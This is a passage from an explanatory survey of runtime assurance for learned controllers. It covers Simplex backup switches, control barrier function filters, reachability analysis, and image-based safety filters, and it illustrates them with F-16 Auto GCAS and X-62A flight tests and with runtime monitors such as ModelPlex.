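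The method requires an engineer to supply the guarantees, and they must not depend on one another in a circle, so it suits a line of cars better than a junction where each driver is waiting for the others. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates part of this work by starting from one safety rule for the whole group and searching for sets of individual obligations that together ensure it. The controllers then learn which of these sets earns them the most reward, so learning affects how they share responsibility for safety but cannot change the rule itself.

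## When should a simpler backup controller take over?

A shield that blocks an action must replace it with another. For a moving machine, one safe action is rarely enough. A fast car, for example, needs several seconds of braking before it is out of danger. Engineers therefore often add a second controller that can carry out a complete safe manoeuvre. This arrangement is called the *Simplex architecture*. An unverified primary controller normally runs the machine, and a switch selects whether it or a verified backup controller has control.

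Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, repeat a comparison with a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student can drive as long as the instructor can still prevent an accident. A switch that always chose the backup would be safe but useless, so the designer has to work out the last moment when the backup would still succeed.

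### Why the proof does not depend on the primary controller

In Simplex, the safe set contains the states from which the backup could keep every rule satisfied if it took over immediately. In the basic algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the switch uses a model of the machine to predict the next state that each command from the primary controller would produce. If that state is in the safe set, the switch lets the command through, and otherwise the backup acts.

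Suppose the machine starts in the safe set. A command that passes the test keeps it there. A command from the backup does too, because the backup never leaves its own safe set. The machine is therefore still in the set after one step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

The argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands, so it holds even for a controller that tries to cause harm, as does Baheri and Wei's bound for software agents. It requires an accurate model and a switch that works in time.

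### A car approaching a wall

Consider a car moving towards a wall at 20 m/s that can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the switch checks only every 0.1 seconds, 40 m is too late, because the primary controller may accelerate fully until the next check:

- In 0.1 seconds the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 2.025 m.
- Its speed rises to 20.5 m/s.
- Stopping from that speed takes 20.5²/(2 × 5) = 42.025 m.

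The total is 44.05 m, and the backup must take over below that distance if the primary controller could issue any command. A switch that checks the proposed command can sometimes wait longer. The car needs 42 m if the command is to coast and 40 m if it is to brake fully.

More generally, let v be the speed, a the greatest acceleration, b the braking deceleration and τ the time before the brakes take effect. The backup must take over below

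D = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b.

Delays and model errors quickly widen the margin. The slow brakes in the table take an extra 0.3 seconds to respond, and the car may still be accelerating during that time.

| Braking | Takeover distance |
|---|---|
| As expected | 44.05 m |
| Slow to respond | 56.8 m |
| Weak (4 m/s² instead of 5) | 54.6 m |
| Slow and weak | 68.9 m |

Measurement errors increase the total further. If the speedometer may read 0.5 m/s too low, the first figure rises by about 2.1 m, and any error in the measured distance adds its full amount.

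An engineer who is unsure how well the brakes work has to set the threshold for the worst case. With a threshold of 68.9 m, the switch would overrule a primary controller that was going to start braking at 60 m, even if the brakes worked perfectly and 40 m would have been enough. Better measurements of the brakes would reduce these false blocks without any change to either controller.

### Computing the safe set in advance or testing it online

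One formula describes the safe set of a car on a straight road, so an engineer can work it out in advance. The switch then needs very little computing power. Hobbs and colleagues warn that working out the safe set in advance becomes difficult for complicated machines, and that the sets engineers compute may be much smaller than the true ones, in which case the backup takes over too early.

Alternatively, the switch can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check. It predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to and simulates the backup from there. It accepts the command only if the simulated machine breaks no rule on the way and ends in a *backup set*, a smaller set of states in which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the car, this could be standing still in front of the wall. An aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air, can circle in clear airspace.

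Suppose the car is 44 m from the wall and the primary controller proposes full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the car would be 41.975 m away and moving at 20.5 m/s. It would need 42.025 m to stop, so the simulated car hits the wall and the switch rejects the command. From 45 m, the simulated car stops 0.95 m short of the wall, and the switch accepts the command.

An online test adapts easily. If the road becomes wet, the program only has to change the braking figure in the simulation, whereas a precomputed set would need recalculating. But predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. A simulation also checks a limited number of moments, so it could miss a brief violation between two of them. Designers can combine the two methods by computing a larger backup set in advance, which shortens the manoeuvre the switch has to simulate.

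Online simulation can make it unnecessary to verify the backup controller. Each time the switch accepts a command, it has just found a complete safe manoeuvre, which it can store. If the backup fails to find a new one at the next check, the machine carries out the stored one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a program nobody understands could therefore propose the manoeuvres, as long as a reliable monitor checks them. The simulator and the monitor then have to be verified instead.

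A single simulated path does not account for uncertainty. Musau and colleagues instead computed all the states that a one-tenth-scale racing car might reach over a short period. Their switch activated the backup if any of these states touched an obstacle or overlapped with the positions that another car might reach. They based the calculation on the primary controller's command, not the backup's manoeuvre, so the period had to be long enough to leave the backup room to act. They also assumed that other cars would keep their speed and direction, which would be wrong if an opponent swerved.

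### When to hand control back

After a takeover, the switch needs a rule for returning control. An *unlatched* switch returns it as soon as the primary controller's command passes the test again. A *latched* switch waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed time or a person's approval.

Unlatched switches can cause abrupt changes. Suppose the car is 44 m from the wall and its primary controller always commands full acceleration. The switch brakes for a tenth of a second, which slows the car just enough for the switch to allow the next command. The car then accelerates for a tenth of a second, and the switch has to brake it to a stop 5 cm from the wall. Such rapid changes can wear out machinery and alarm passengers. Latching reduces them but keeps the primary controller out of use for longer. A safety filter can avoid them by correcting commands gradually.

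### A backup for fighter pilots

The best-documented backup of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), takes over from human pilots. It has flown on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the ground ahead, built from stored elevation data. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system acts when the two touch. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

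On 5 May 2016, a foreign student training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a dive. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover. According to the aviation site Fighter Sweep, the aircraft was at 10,800 feet on the second call and fell another 2,000 feet in just under two seconds. As the instructor called a third time, Auto GCAS started its manoeuvre at 8,760 feet, with the aircraft flying at 652 knots (about 750 miles per hour). The student woke up and began to pull back on the stick, but the aircraft was already rolling upright. It levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

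Hobbs and colleagues explain that the designers ranked preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering with normal flying. For example, the system must not act during landing or mid-air refuelling. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

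The designers therefore needed a measure of "too early". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still succeed. An automatic recovery that starts within that limit doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Any allowance for delay, sensor error or an inaccurate map has to fit within the 1.5 seconds, or the system will annoy pilots. Before the system entered service, a test team flew about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

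The latest count credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave these figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. They may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's own page, *Auto GCAS*, gives the same figures but describes plans for June 2019 as still to come. The Air Force Research Laboratory had counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft after a save in July 2020.

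Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with another fighter, the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin was sure of only one. The evidence for a save in the May 2016 case is stronger than in most, because the pilot was unconscious for much of the dive. A count of saves also leaves out how often the system acted unnecessarily or failed to act.

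### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has used the same principle to test learned controllers on a full-size fighter, a modified two-seat F-16 called the X-62A VISTA. In late 2022, several teams flew AI programs on it for the first time. DARPA (2023) reported that a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong.

The aircraft also has an automatic layer of protection from the 1990s, which The Air Current describes as a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that after a trip things still seem to be going badly at first and then slowly improve. A late takeover should feel like this, because the backup starts close to the edge of its safe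 set.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* that experiments on the X-62A have to stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle, which gives the safety pilot room to recover. For a proposed test of a neural network in formation flight, they planned a separate safety filter to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its test area. The safety trips would have been a second layer behind the filter, and the human pilot a third.

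In 2023, an AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the programme had only 21 test flights, and the result doesn't show how often the automatic trips acted.

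The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, but the school did not change the safety trips. Gray told The Air Current that leaving them alone was "hugely important" because the programs flying the aircraft were completely unproven.

Newer tests have given the AI harder tasks. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes an AI trained in simulation to evade missiles. Student test pilots flew it through more than 100 test points on the X-62A, and engineers could change the AI and load the new version within hours. The project also tested programs that monitor whether the AI behaves in the air as it did in simulation. Test pilots were again on board and could disconnect the AI (The Aviationist, 2026).

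In April 2026, another AI used live infrared sensor data to steer the X-62A towards an airborne target. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop (2026). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel project that tested stricter safety rules that prevent an AI from exceeding limits set by the user, but gives no figures for how well the rules worked. A human pilot can rescue the X-62A if its automatic layers fail, so its record is weaker evidence for aircraft with nobody on board.

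### A standard for unmanned aircraft

The ASTM International standard F3269 covers runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a way to certify an aircraft whose primary controller is too complex for existing certification methods. It requires strong evidence for the backup controller, the safety monitor and the switching logic instead of the primary controller. The first version followed the Simplex design, and the second also allowed safety filters.

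The standard also covers aircraft with several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft and staying out of forbidden airspace. Verifying each backup separately is easier than verifying one that does everything, but two dangers can arise at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most serious danger first, as a human pilot would. It might climb to avoid the ground and enter forbidden airspace as a result. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but would take more time and money to develop.

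The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does not prevent mid-air collisions, which the Air Force Research Laboratory says account for about 24% of the aircraft's losses. In 2017, the laboratory successfully tested a system that combines ground and mid-air collision avoidance. It later reported that the system was not in service because it still lacked a suitable encrypted data link for sharing aircraft positions.

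### A safe backup has to exist

All of these guarantees assume that some safe backup action is available. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Their method, which they tested on the X-62A with a human pilot at the controls, starts from a known backup manoeuvre and a small set of states that the manoeuvre can keep safe, then extends that set by simulation. The method cannot be used unless an engineer can supply the initial set.

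Even a good backup works only from some states. Auto GCAS does not attempt a recovery when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, and it has to warn the pilot that the protection is unavailable. Stopping, the obvious backup for a car, can be dangerous on a railway crossing.

A better backup also gives the primary controller more freedom. If the car in the worked example had brakes twice as strong, the primary controller could stay in control until the car was about 23 m from the wall instead of 44 m.

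## Can an unsafe command be corrected instead of overruled?

A switch replaces the primary controller's whole command, even when a slightly gentler one would be safe. A *safety filter* changes the command only as much as safety requires. Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, which limits how quickly a machine may use up its safety margin.

### Braking gradually

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state. The number is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require every command to satisfy a condition that in its simplest form is

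dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is nearly gone. After t seconds, a machine that started with a margin of h₀ still has at least h₀e^(−αt), which is always above zero. Earlier versions of the condition did not let h fall at all, which would stop a car from approaching a wall even from a kilometre away.

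The car from the switching example moves towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed and u its acceleration. It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a natural margin is h = d − v²/10. Differentiating gives dh/dt = −v − vu/5. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 5(h/v − 1), or u ≤ 5(h/20 − 1) at 20 m/s. The table shows the highest acceleration that each method allows at that speed, in m/s², with negative numbers for braking.

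| Distance | h | Filter, α = 1 | Filter, α = 2 | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 45 m | 5 m | −3.75 | −2.5 | 5 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

An optimiser then picks the permitted command closest to the requested one. At 50 m with α = 1, it replaces a request to accelerate with braking at 2.5 m/s², but leaves a request to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged. For a machine with several controls, such as steering and brakes, it minimises the squared difference between the requested and permitted commands. If the controls enter the equations of motion linearly, this is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve very quickly. Ames and colleagues mention controllers based on such programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

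Suppose the car is 60 m away and its primary controller keeps commanding it to coast. The filter brakes gently at first, reaching about 3 m/s² after one second and 4 m/s² after two. A switch would let the car coast for 0.9 seconds, until it was 42 m away, and then brake at the full 5 m/s².

The drawback is that the filter intervenes earlier than the switch. With α = 1, it starts to limit acceleration at 80 m, whereas the switch allows full acceleration down to about 44 m. Raising α delays the intervention but makes the braking harsher. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, shows that α must also stay below 10 per second if the filter acts every 0.1 seconds. Otherwise, a single step could use up the whole margin.

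### When no command is good enough

The car always has a permitted command inside its safe set, because h already accounts for the strength of the brakes. A simpler choice, such as h = d, would not work. Its rate of change is −v however hard the car brakes or accelerates, so the filter could not use the condition to choose a command. Ames and colleagues show how to build a barrier function in such cases, but their method may fail when the controls have limits, and they left that problem open.

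Rules can also conflict. Suppose a second rule forbids braking harder than 2 m/s² because passengers are standing. At 50 m, the barrier condition requires at least 2.5 m/s², so no command satisfies both rules and the optimiser has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that an engineer can run in advance to show that a solution will always exist within a given region. The tests apply only to systems with linear equations of motion, which excludes many robots.

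### Computing the largest safe set

Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine is difficult, and Hsu and colleagues note that there is no general method for doing so. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is more systematic. It computes the largest safe set and the safest command from every state, assuming the worst possible disturbances, such as wind. An absolute shield on a grid does much the same, but it only marks each state as safe or unsafe. Reachability analysis gives each state a value V, the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have if it follows the safest commands under those worst-case disturbances.

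Let g(x) be the present margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Let x′ be the next state, which depends on the command u and the disturbance w. The value satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), maxᵤ min_w V(x′) }.

The computation starts with V = g and applies this equation repeatedly until the values settle. The largest safe set contains every state where V is at least zero.

For the car with no disturbance, V is the distance left after full braking, which is the same h as before. If a slope could reduce the car's maximum deceleration by up to 1 m/s², the car may need 20²/8 = 50 m to stop. Its margin at 50 m is then zero, so it must brake fully there.

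The usual method stores V on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables, as a discrete shield's model does. With 100 points per variable, the grid needs 10,000 points for the car's distance and speed, and a trillion for six variables. A drone described by its position, orientation and rates of motion has 12 variables and would need 10²⁴ points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Beyond that, engineers have to split the system into parts, approximate V or accept a smaller safe set.

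Filters based on V usually switch to the safest command when V is about to become negative, which can cause the same abrupt changes as an unlatched switch. But if V is smooth enough, it is also a valid barrier function. An engineer who can compute V can then use it in the optimiser and get both the largest safe set and gradual corrections.

### Searching for a safe plan at each step

At every step, a *predictive safety filter* searches for a plan, a short sequence of commands that breaks no rule and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. This avoids computing a large safe set in advance. Among the plans that qualify, the filter chooses the one whose first command is closest to the one the controller requested. The machine carries out that command, and the filter searches again from the new state. If a search fails, the machine continues with the last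 successful plan. The filter resembles a switch that simulates a backup manoeuvre, but it chooses the manoeuvre as well as checking it.

A version called *tube MPC* (for "model predictive control") allows for disturbances by surrounding the planned path with a tube of states that the machine might reach. The whole tube must stay clear of obstacles. The planner also reserves some control power to correct deviations, so the plan cannot use full braking.

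A small correction now can require a harsh one later. If the car is 44 m from the wall and requests full acceleration, a predictive filter acting every 0.1 seconds allows about 4.9 m/s² of acceleration, because the car can still just stop in time. In the next step it must brake at the full 5 m/s². The barrier filter with α = 1 would already be braking at 4 m/s² at 44 m. Filters built on safe sets typically intervene only at the boundary, according to Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, turns the set into a barrier function with a single parameter that controls how early the filter acts.

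### The fallback behind every filter

Hsu and colleagues show that these methods have the same three parts: a fallback policy, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after a proposed command, and a rule for intervening if it would not. They prove that the safety argument for the Simplex switch holds for any filter with these parts, provided the fallback works at the start.

A barrier filter also has a fallback, though nobody has to program it separately. It is the command that raises h fastest, which for the car is full braking. In reachability analysis the fallback is the policy that maximises V, and in a predictive filter it is the rest of the last successful plan. The filter only has to keep the fallback available, so the machine may never use it.

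In theory, an engineer could build a perfect filter from the largest safe set. It would block only commands that would take the robot out of that set, so developers could train the controller only for its task without losing any performance that could be achieved safely. But nobody can compute such a filter for most useful robots.

### When the machine does not behave as modelled

A *robust* guarantee covers every disturbance within stated bounds, such as wind up to 10 m/s. A *probabilistic* guarantee assumes that disturbances follow a known distribution and allows a small chance of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but risky for a car, because the most dangerous events are often rare enough to be missed in a statistical assessment.

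Reachability analysis and tube MPC include the bounds in their calculations. Barrier functions also have some built-in tolerance. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses this tolerance when the real dynamics differ from the model. If an error pushes the machine out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the condition requires h to rise again. This works only if the machine has control power to spare. At 38 m, for example, the car has h = −2 and would have to brake at 5.5 m/s², but its limit is 5 m/s².

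Wide bounds can also make a machine useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe enough gap to merge into moderate traffic and took the exit instead. Some filters narrow the bounds while running, for instance by observing how a nearby driver behaves. These filters usually can't guarantee safety at all times, since the driver may suddenly behave differently.

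### Filters that work from camera images

All of these filters need a state and a formula for the margin. Nobody knows how to write a formula for how close a bag of sweets is to spilling, although a person can easily recognise a spill in a picture. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore learns the whole filter from images.

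They first trained a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how the latent state will change after each action. They trained it on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm, including 150 in which the arm spilled the sweets. People labelled the images that showed a spill, and a second network learned to recognise spills from the latent state. They then used reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions to approximate V and a fallback policy.

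In a simulated driving task, this filter could be compared with an exact solution. The exact controller could avoid a crash from 250 starting states. The image-based fallback avoided a crash from 240 of these, and a learned fallback given the car's true position avoided one from 246, so working from images was only slightly less effective in this simple setting.

On the real arm, they filtered a controller that had learned a bad way of lifting an open bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and a new tablecloth. It failed with two of the three M&M's bags they tried, which were stiffer than the Skittles bags in the training data. The researchers suspect that the world model recognised the new bags as similar but could not predict how they would move.

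This filter could only accept or overrule a command, which could leave the robot safe but stuck. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) set out to correct commands instead. They found the original training method unsuitable because a network trained only to separate spills from non-spills gives almost every safe state the same score, so the scores don't show that one action is riskier than another until the last moment. They added a training penalty that makes the score change gradually, and trained the value estimate on the kinds of action the task controller takes. Their filter scores about 7,600 candidate actions in 10 milliseconds and picks the acceptable one closest to the requested command.

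The table shows the results of 60 attempts per method to lift an open bag with a robot arm.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Correction, without the new penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Correction, with the new penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Correcting commands helped only once the score changed gradually. Even then, the arm stalled in 60% of attempts from one of the three starting positions, because the corrections sometimes took the controller into situations it had not learned to handle.

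The failure to avoid can be chosen after training. *AnySafe* (2025) describes an image-based filter that a user can redirect while it is running by supplying a picture of that failure.

Tests on a walking robot show how much the sensors matter. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) tested learned filters on a Unitree G1 humanoid in ten layouts where it would have hit a bin near its path without them. The filters replaced the robot's speed and turning commands when its estimated safety fell too low. After further training on 157 recordings from the real robot, the filters that used a camera and a laser scanner hit the bin in one layout out of ten, while those that used only a camera hit it in four or five. With so few trials, one collision in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

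### When the world model is wrong

A world model that wrongly predicts a harmless outcome can make a filter overconfident. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that treats the model's uncertainty as a hazard in itself and steers the robot away from states where uncertainty is high. The filter measures uncertainty by how much several learned predictors disagree.

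Predictors can also agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement between predictors hardly changed, and the filter of Seo and colleagues failed to prevent a crash.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. They use recent errors to set the radius of a region around the new prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find in that region. When the model predicts well, the region is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery area, the errors grew and the filter steered away in time.

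They also ran 480 hardware trials in which a robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the filters received outdated images, the best of three earlier filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. It can respond only after the model has made errors, so it may be too late if the first error leads straight to an accident.

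### Which guarantees survive learning?

When the controller is the only learned part, an exact filter keeps its full guarantee, as long as its model of the machine and its bounds on disturbances are right.

The fallback can be learned too, provided that a trusted simulation covering all the allowed disturbances checks it before every step. A bad fallback then makes the filter intervene more often but does not make it unsafe. A learned barrier function can also guarantee safety if someone proves that the barrier condition holds throughout the safe set, but this is hard to prove for large networks.

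The guarantee no longer holds when a network assesses safety and nothing verifies its output. Wabersich and colleagues offer a learned approximation that runs faster than their exact filter, but state that the formal guarantees apply only to the exact version. The image-based filters have even less basis for a guarantee, because the world model, the failure classifier and the value estimate can all be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their filters has a formal safety guarantee.

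Learned filters can have statistical guarantees, but these can be weak. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the world model's error exceeds the radius that their filter allows for. With the settings from the tomato trials, the limit for a long run is about 45% of steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. It applies to prediction errors and does not limit the number of accidents. It also assumes that new runs resemble the recordings used to set the limit, but the filter's interventions can make them different.

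## How does a monitor notice that a safety guarantee no longer applies?

A safety proof always applies to a model of the system. A shield's guarantee may depend on wind diverting a drone 5% of the time, and it is void on a day when the true figure is 20%. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) write in *ModelPlex* that once the real system stops fitting the model, "all bets are off". A runtime monitor watches the system while it operates and raises an alarm when the system no longer fits the model.

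A monitor can check whether the system has broken a rule, whether an assumption in the model has failed, or whether the controller is receiving inputs unlike its training data. Rule checks give definite answers but may come too late to prevent harm. Assumption checks can come earlier, but they need a written model. Many learned controllers don't have one, so engineers can only compare new inputs with the training data.

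### Turning a rule into an automaton

Engineers write rules about sequences of events in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, shows how to turn such a rule into an automaton that reads one event at a time and outputs "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet known".

An automaton with three states can monitor the rule "no take-off until the battery check has passed". It starts in a waiting state, where its output is "not yet known". The automaton moves to "satisfied" if the check passes, or to "violated" if the drone takes off first. Any other event leaves it waiting.

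The general method builds two automata and runs them side by side. One detects when every possible continuation would satisfy the rule, and the other detects when every possible continuation would break it. Until one succeeds, the monitor outputs "not yet known". A definite verdict is permanent because it already covers everything that could happen next. Requiring a verdict to cover every continuation also limits which verdicts are possible.

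| Rule | Can be found satisfied | Can be found violated |
|---|---|---|
| The drone always stays below 120 m | No | Yes |
| The drone eventually lands | Yes | No |
| No take-off until the check has passed | Yes | Yes |
| The drone returns to its charger again and again, forever | No | No |

A monitor can't confirm or refute the last rule from any finite record, so it would output "not yet known" forever. If the rule includes a deadline, such as "at least every two hours", the monitor can detect violations.

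### Checking the model's assumptions

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex checks whether the system still behaves like the model in the safety proof. A monitor that checks only the safety rule reports a tank overflow after it has happened.

Their example is a water tank that must never hold more than m litres. A controller sets the net inflow f, in litres per second, and acts again within ε seconds at the latest. If the tank now holds x litres, the proof requires −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, which keeps the level at or below m until the next decision. ModelPlex derives three checks from the model:

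- The *controller monitor* checks the command. With m = 10, x = 9.5 and ε = 1, it allows an inflow of up to 0.5. If the controller requests 0.8, a verified fallback command replaces the request.
- The *model monitor* checks the result. If the tank held 8 litres and the inflow was 0.4 for one second, it should now hold 8.4. A reading of 8.7 means that something outside the model has happened, perhaps a stuck valve. The tank is far from full, but the proof no longer applies.
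- The *prediction monitor* allows for limited errors in advance. If the true inflow may exceed the command by 0.2, a command of 0.4 at 9.5 litres could bring the level to 10.1. This monitor therefore allows at most 0.3.

A theorem prover derives the model monitor before the system runs. It starts from the statement that at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one, reduces this statement to arithmetic, and proves that the arithmetic implies the statement. During operation, a program only has to insert the measured values. In practice the check needs some tolerance, because real pipes and sensors never match the equations exactly.

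The model monitor can detect a deviation only after it has happened. The fallback is sure to work in time only if deviations have a known limit that the prediction monitor takes into account. Without such a limit, Mitsch and Platzer's method can only try to reduce the damage as early as possible.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car obeying certain limits would never hit the car ahead. They wanted to apply the proof to a neural network driving in a standard simulator, but found that the simulator didn't match its written specification. The specification said that the "brake" command always slowed a moving car. In the simulator's default set-up, the command lowered a target speed by one step, so a car moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and speed up.

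The researchers trained a new network with direct control of the brakes, but other differences remained. Their shield was meant to act only while the traffic moved as the model predicted, and a strict check would have switched it off in most situations. They relaxed the check to test only whether the cars were still in a state covered by the proof. This kept the shield on more often, but the check no longer tested whether the cars moved as the proof assumed.

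### When the probabilities are wrong

A single observed transition that a model rules out shows that the model is wrong. A wrong probability takes longer to detect. Suppose a model assumes that wind diverts a drone on 5% of its moves, but the true rate is 10%. The drone will be diverted twice in 20 moves on average, but at the assumed rate it would also be diverted two or more times in about 26% of 20-move runs.

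*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for this problem. Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state. The monitor then scores this prediction against what happened and keeps a running average of the scores, with an error margin that holds at all times with a chosen probability. It can also give more weight to transitions that matter for safety.

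The monitor was tested on deliberately corrupted versions of eight standard models. When the corruption swapped likely and unlikely transitions, the monitor needed between 29 and 52 observations on average to establish that the corrupted model was worse than the true one. When the corruption added small random errors, the monitor needed 71 to 105 observations in five cases and reached no decision within 1,000 in the other three. Real users would not have the true model and would have to compare against a cruder one.

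### Unfamiliar inputs

Engineers monitor a neural network that works from camera images by looking for *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data, because the network has no list of assumptions to check. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots in uncontrolled settings will inevitably encounter such inputs and then become hard to predict.

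An unfamiliar input can still be safe. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) compared several alarms for a simulated quadcopter. An alarm based only on distance from recorded safe flights performed badly, because a new starting point could be far from every recorded flight and still be safe. Comparing each state with both safe and unsafe examples produced fewer false alarms.

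Published accuracy figures can also be misleading. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) re-tested FIPER, a monitor that combines measures of how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain its actions are. In a task called PushT, FIPER raised an alarm in 98% of failed runs but also in 56% of successful ones. A simple timer, which used no sensors and raised an alarm when a run had lasted too long, caught every failure and gave false alarms in only 6% of successful runs.

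The clock does well because a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, whereas a failing robot usually continues until time runs out. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. An alarm that ignores its inputs scores 50%. The last column covers only runs still going after a quarter of the maximum time. The clock also scores 50% there, because all of these runs have lasted equally long at that point.

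| Task | FIPER, whole run | Clock, whole run | FIPER, first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Stacking | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| PushT | 71% | 97% | 53% |
| Pretzel | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| PushChair | 97% | 100% | Too few runs |

FIPER did better on a measure that rewards early alarms, where the clock never significantly beat it. After a quarter of the time, it also did better than chance on Sorting and Stacking, but not on PushT. Li and colleagues separately tested 1,248 runs with another robot controller. Adding camera images to information about the robot's own state and actions raised the probability of ranking a failed run as riskier than a successful one by only about a third of a percentage point. It is still unclear whether such monitors can give useful early warning.

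### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these monitors produce a danger score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. *Conformal calibration* sets this threshold from recorded unsafe cases.

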